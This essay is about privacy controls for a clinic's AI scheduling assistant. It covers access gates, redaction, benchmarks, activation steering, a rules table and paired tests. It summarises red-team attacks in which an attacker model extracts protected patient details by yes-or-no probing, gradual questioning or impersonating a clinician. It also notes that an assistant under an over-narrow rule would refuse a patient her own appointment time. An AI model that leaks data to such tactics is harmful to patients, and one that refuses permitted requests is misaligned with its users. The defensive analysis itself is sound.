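The gate does not test purpose separately from role and assignment. If Whitfield's doctor wanted the appointment list in order to sell vitamins, the role and the assignment would both be valid and the gate would release it. The gate also treats each document as a unit, so it can't release a diagnosis while holding back a billing code in the same record. And it enforces the policy it is given, even a bad one. The instructions that Thornton and colleagues gave the labelling models mention only public materials for patients. A scheduling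 assistant with that rule would refuse to tell Whitfield the time of the appointment.

Some systems can withhold part of a document. *Minim* (2026) describes a program on the user's side that keeps, generalises or removes each element of a page before the AI agent sees it, according to how sensitive the element is and whether the task needs it. In a test with 662 cases, this reduced the paper's measure of leakage by 89.9% compared with showing the agent everything. But such a program has to judge what a task needs, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a fixed gate avoids.

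### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could instead write the privacy policy into the assistant's instructions and rely on the assistant to follow it. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,852 synthetic cases. Each model received a document, a task and a written policy, then talked to another model that tried to extract protected details. The strongest models withheld over 99% of the protected details. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% but shared only 75% of what the task required, while Apertus 70B withheld just 58% and shared 82%.

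Direct requests were among the easier attacks to resist. Asking a series of yes-or-no questions harmed privacy the most, and gradual questioning over several turns was also effective. The true leakage rate may be higher than measured, because the scoring checks for the protected details themselves and can miss a paraphrase.

One kind of policy in the benchmark sets conditions such as "share medications only if asked by a clinician", and in one kind of attack the other party poses as a clinician. A model can't obey that policy reliably by reading more carefully, because nothing in the conversation proves who is asking.

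Developers can also train a model to handle personal information better. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that training models to reason about contextual integrity reduces inappropriate disclosure, but object that the model still makes the decision. A related technique, steering, changes a model's internal state while it is producing an answer. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) used it in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* They first wrote scenarios that varied one parameter of contextual integrity at a time, such as the recipient. From the model's internal states they calculated a direction associated with each parameter, and then added the directions together:

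```
h′ = h + α (v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)
```

Here h is a list of numbers representing the model's state at one layer, each v is a direction, and α sets the strength of the change.

Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could be used to predict almost perfectly, from the models' internal states, whether a synthetic scenario was appropriate. Yet Llama 3.1 8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays. They conclude that models represent privacy norms but fail to act on them. That may be partly true, but the synthetic scenarios contain strong hints about the answer. One inappropriate example has a doctor discussing a diagnosis "at a dinner party with friends for casual conversation". On ConfAIde, which other researchers wrote, the classifier scored up to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

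Steering reduced the 42.5% to either 5% or 0.5%, since the paper gives both figures. (The improvement it reports, 98.8%, fits 0.5%.) On two benchmarks that played no part in calculating the directions, the share of answers that leaked changed like this:

| Model | ConfAIde | PrivaCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24.1% → 0.0% | 18.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 38.5% → 15.2% | 16.5% → 12.0% |
| Mistral | 25.9% → 1.9% | 10.7% → 0.7% |
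| Llama 2 | 23.7% → 43.3% | 22.5% → 19.3% |

Steering made Llama 2 leak much more on ConfAIde. When Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 along only one of the three directions, at half the strength, leakage rose from 24.1% to between 53% and 63%. They also report that steering along all three can lower general answer quality. All four models are small and old, and the method requires developers to have access to a model's internal states.

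A model can't learn from training or steering which patients a nurse is looking after this week. But both could help with decisions that a gate can't make. For example, a doctor who is entitled to read a record may ask the assistant to write to a patient's school, and the assistant then has to leave out whatever the school doesn't need. So it makes sense to use a gate to control which records the assistant can read, and a well-trained model, perhaps with a run-time classifier, to control what it writes from them.

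### The clinic's norms as a table

For the scheduling assistant, the people with authority over the clinic's rules might agree on these:

| Rule | Recipient | Information | Purpose | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient | Own appointment details | Attending the appointment | Login to that patient's account | Send |
| 2 | Doctor | Patients' appointment details | Preparing for visits | Staff login, patient in this doctor's appointment book, request from the visit-preparation screen | Send |
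| 3 | Employer | Date and time of an appointment | Confirming an absence | Patient's signed authorisation naming this employer, still in force | Send the date and time only |
| 4 | Activity log | Request number, rule and result | Fixing faults | No patient details in the entry | Write |
| 5 | Any other case | Anything about a patient | Any | None | Withhold and refer to reception |

The software tries rules 1 to 4 and falls back on rule 5 if none of them applies. The four requests for the line "Dana Whitfield, 555-0142, Thursday 9:40" now come out differently:

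| Request | What the clinic's systems show | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfield asks | The login and the appointment belong to the same patient | 1 | The assistant sends the line |
| The doctor asks for Thursday's list | The doctor is signed in, on the right screen, and due to see Whitfield on Thursday | 2 | The assistant sends the line |
| The employer asks | There is no authorisation on file | 5 | The assistant withholds the line |
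| The assistant writes to its log | The destination is the log | 4 | The log records "request 8817, rule 1, sent" |

The wording of a refusal can also reveal sensitive information. If the assistant replies "I can't discuss Dana Whitfield's appointment," the employer learns that there is one. The assistant should give the same answer whether or not the person has ever been to the clinic.

Rule 4 doesn't depend on who can open the log. If a programmer leaves the log exposed to the web, as in the original example, readers will find request numbers but no patient information.

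The purpose and action columns are there because the same information can be essential for one purpose and useless for another. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, using 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time and had another model score the new answers. Removing health information lowered the score by 5.78 points in personal conversations but raised it by 0.19 when the user wanted a task carried out. For those tasks, answers scored 14.04 points lower when health details were replaced with invented ones than when they were left out. A policy should therefore treat masking and replacement as separate actions.

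The table can also make an ordinary detector more useful. Once rule 1 has released Whitfield's line, the software can give the detector an allowlist containing that name, number and time, valid only for this reply. The detector should then ignore those and flag any other patient's name or number. This catches mistakes by the assistant, such as repeating something from an earlier conversation, which a gate like Privacy Conductor doesn't cover.

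### What the conversation can't establish

Anyone can type "I'm Dr Patel and this is urgent". If the software took the facts in its condition column from the conversation, a good liar would get the same access as a doctor. Those facts have to come from systems that the person asking can't rewrite:

| Fact | Where it should come from | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login | A name, date of birth or e-mail signature |
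| Current role | The staff account and the program in use | "I'm a doctor" |
| Relationship to the patient | The appointment book or assignment list | "She's my patient" |
| Authorisation | The clinic's consent records | A description of a signed form |
| Destination | The address or file the software will actually write to | The assistant's account of where the message is going |

The conversation can still show what somebody wants, such as Thursday's appointment instead of next month's. Requests made in it can also safely make the rules stricter. If someone using Whitfield's account writes "don't tell my employer anything", the assistant can stop using the authorisation at once and let reception confirm the change later, because a mistaken pause usually causes only a delay. Granting a new authorisation should require the proper form.

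Purpose is the hardest fact to establish. An open visit-preparation screen is better evidence of purpose than a reason the doctor types, but the doctor could still copy the list and misuse it. The clinic has to deal with such misuse through access records and discipline.

All this depends on accurate records. If the appointment book still lists a doctor who left the case last month, the gate will release the details to that doctor. Thornton and colleagues assume that another system has already verified each person's role and that everyone acts in good faith, so their test doesn't measure what happens when either assumption fails.

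### Exceptions, tests and defaults

*Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (Asthana, Mahindru and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's system for masking personal data. It warns that an organisation's custom rules need continuing maintenance as laws and business needs change. The system processes new legal documents every week or month, and experts help turn them into rules. It also logs how it handles each item of personal data.

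Exceptions need particular care because, as with the security rules in SigmaHQ, people seldom remove them. Suppose the clinic decides to send a taxi firm the details of patients who have asked for a ride. It could record the exception like this:

```
recipient:  the taxi firm's booking system
send:       name, address and pick-up time
condition:  the patient has asked for a ride to this appointment
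reason:     helps patients who can't drive to attend
owner:      the clinic's transport coordinator
expires:    30 June, when the taxi contract ends
recheck if: the firm changes its booking software or its contract
```

The owner is a job rather than a named employee, so someone is still responsible for the exception when an employee leaves. The "recheck" line is for changes that happen before the expiry date, like the one that turned Google's harmless map keys into secrets. An expiry date can also cause harm. If the contract continues after 30 June but nobody renews the exception, patients will wait for taxis that never come. The software should remind the owner a few weeks before the exception expires.

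The clinic also needs tests in pairs, in which one disclosure is allowed, the other is forbidden, and only one fact differs:

| Should send | Should withhold | Fact that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfield asks for Whitfield's appointment | Another signed-in patient asks for it | Identity |
| Whitfield's doctor asks for it | A doctor who doesn't treat Whitfield asks | Assignment |
| An employer with an authorisation asks | The same employer asks after Whitfield withdraws it | Authorisation |
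| The taxi firm gets the address of a patient who wants a ride | The taxi firm gets the address of a patient who doesn't | Patient's request |

The clinic should run the whole set of tests whenever it changes a rule, the model, the assistant's instructions or a connected system. After editing a rule, it should check both the tests whose answers should change and those whose answers should stay the same, since Jev-Guard's two verdicts failed in different ways. If a language model makes any of the decisions, the clinic should run each test several times, because the answer may vary.

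No table covers every request. Privacy Conductor denies whatever its policy doesn't expressly permit, and rule 5 does the same for the clinic. This default is sensible when a receptionist can sort out a wrongly denied request in a few minutes, but it would be a bad one for an ambulance service. Each deployment's default should therefore depend on how much harm a wrongful denial would do there compared with a wrongful disclosure.

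The clinic can use the requests that reach rule 5 to improve the table. For example, a parent who asks about a child's appointment fits none of the first four rules. If reception approves these requests every week, the clinic should write a rule for parents, with a condition for cases where a court has restricted one parent's access.
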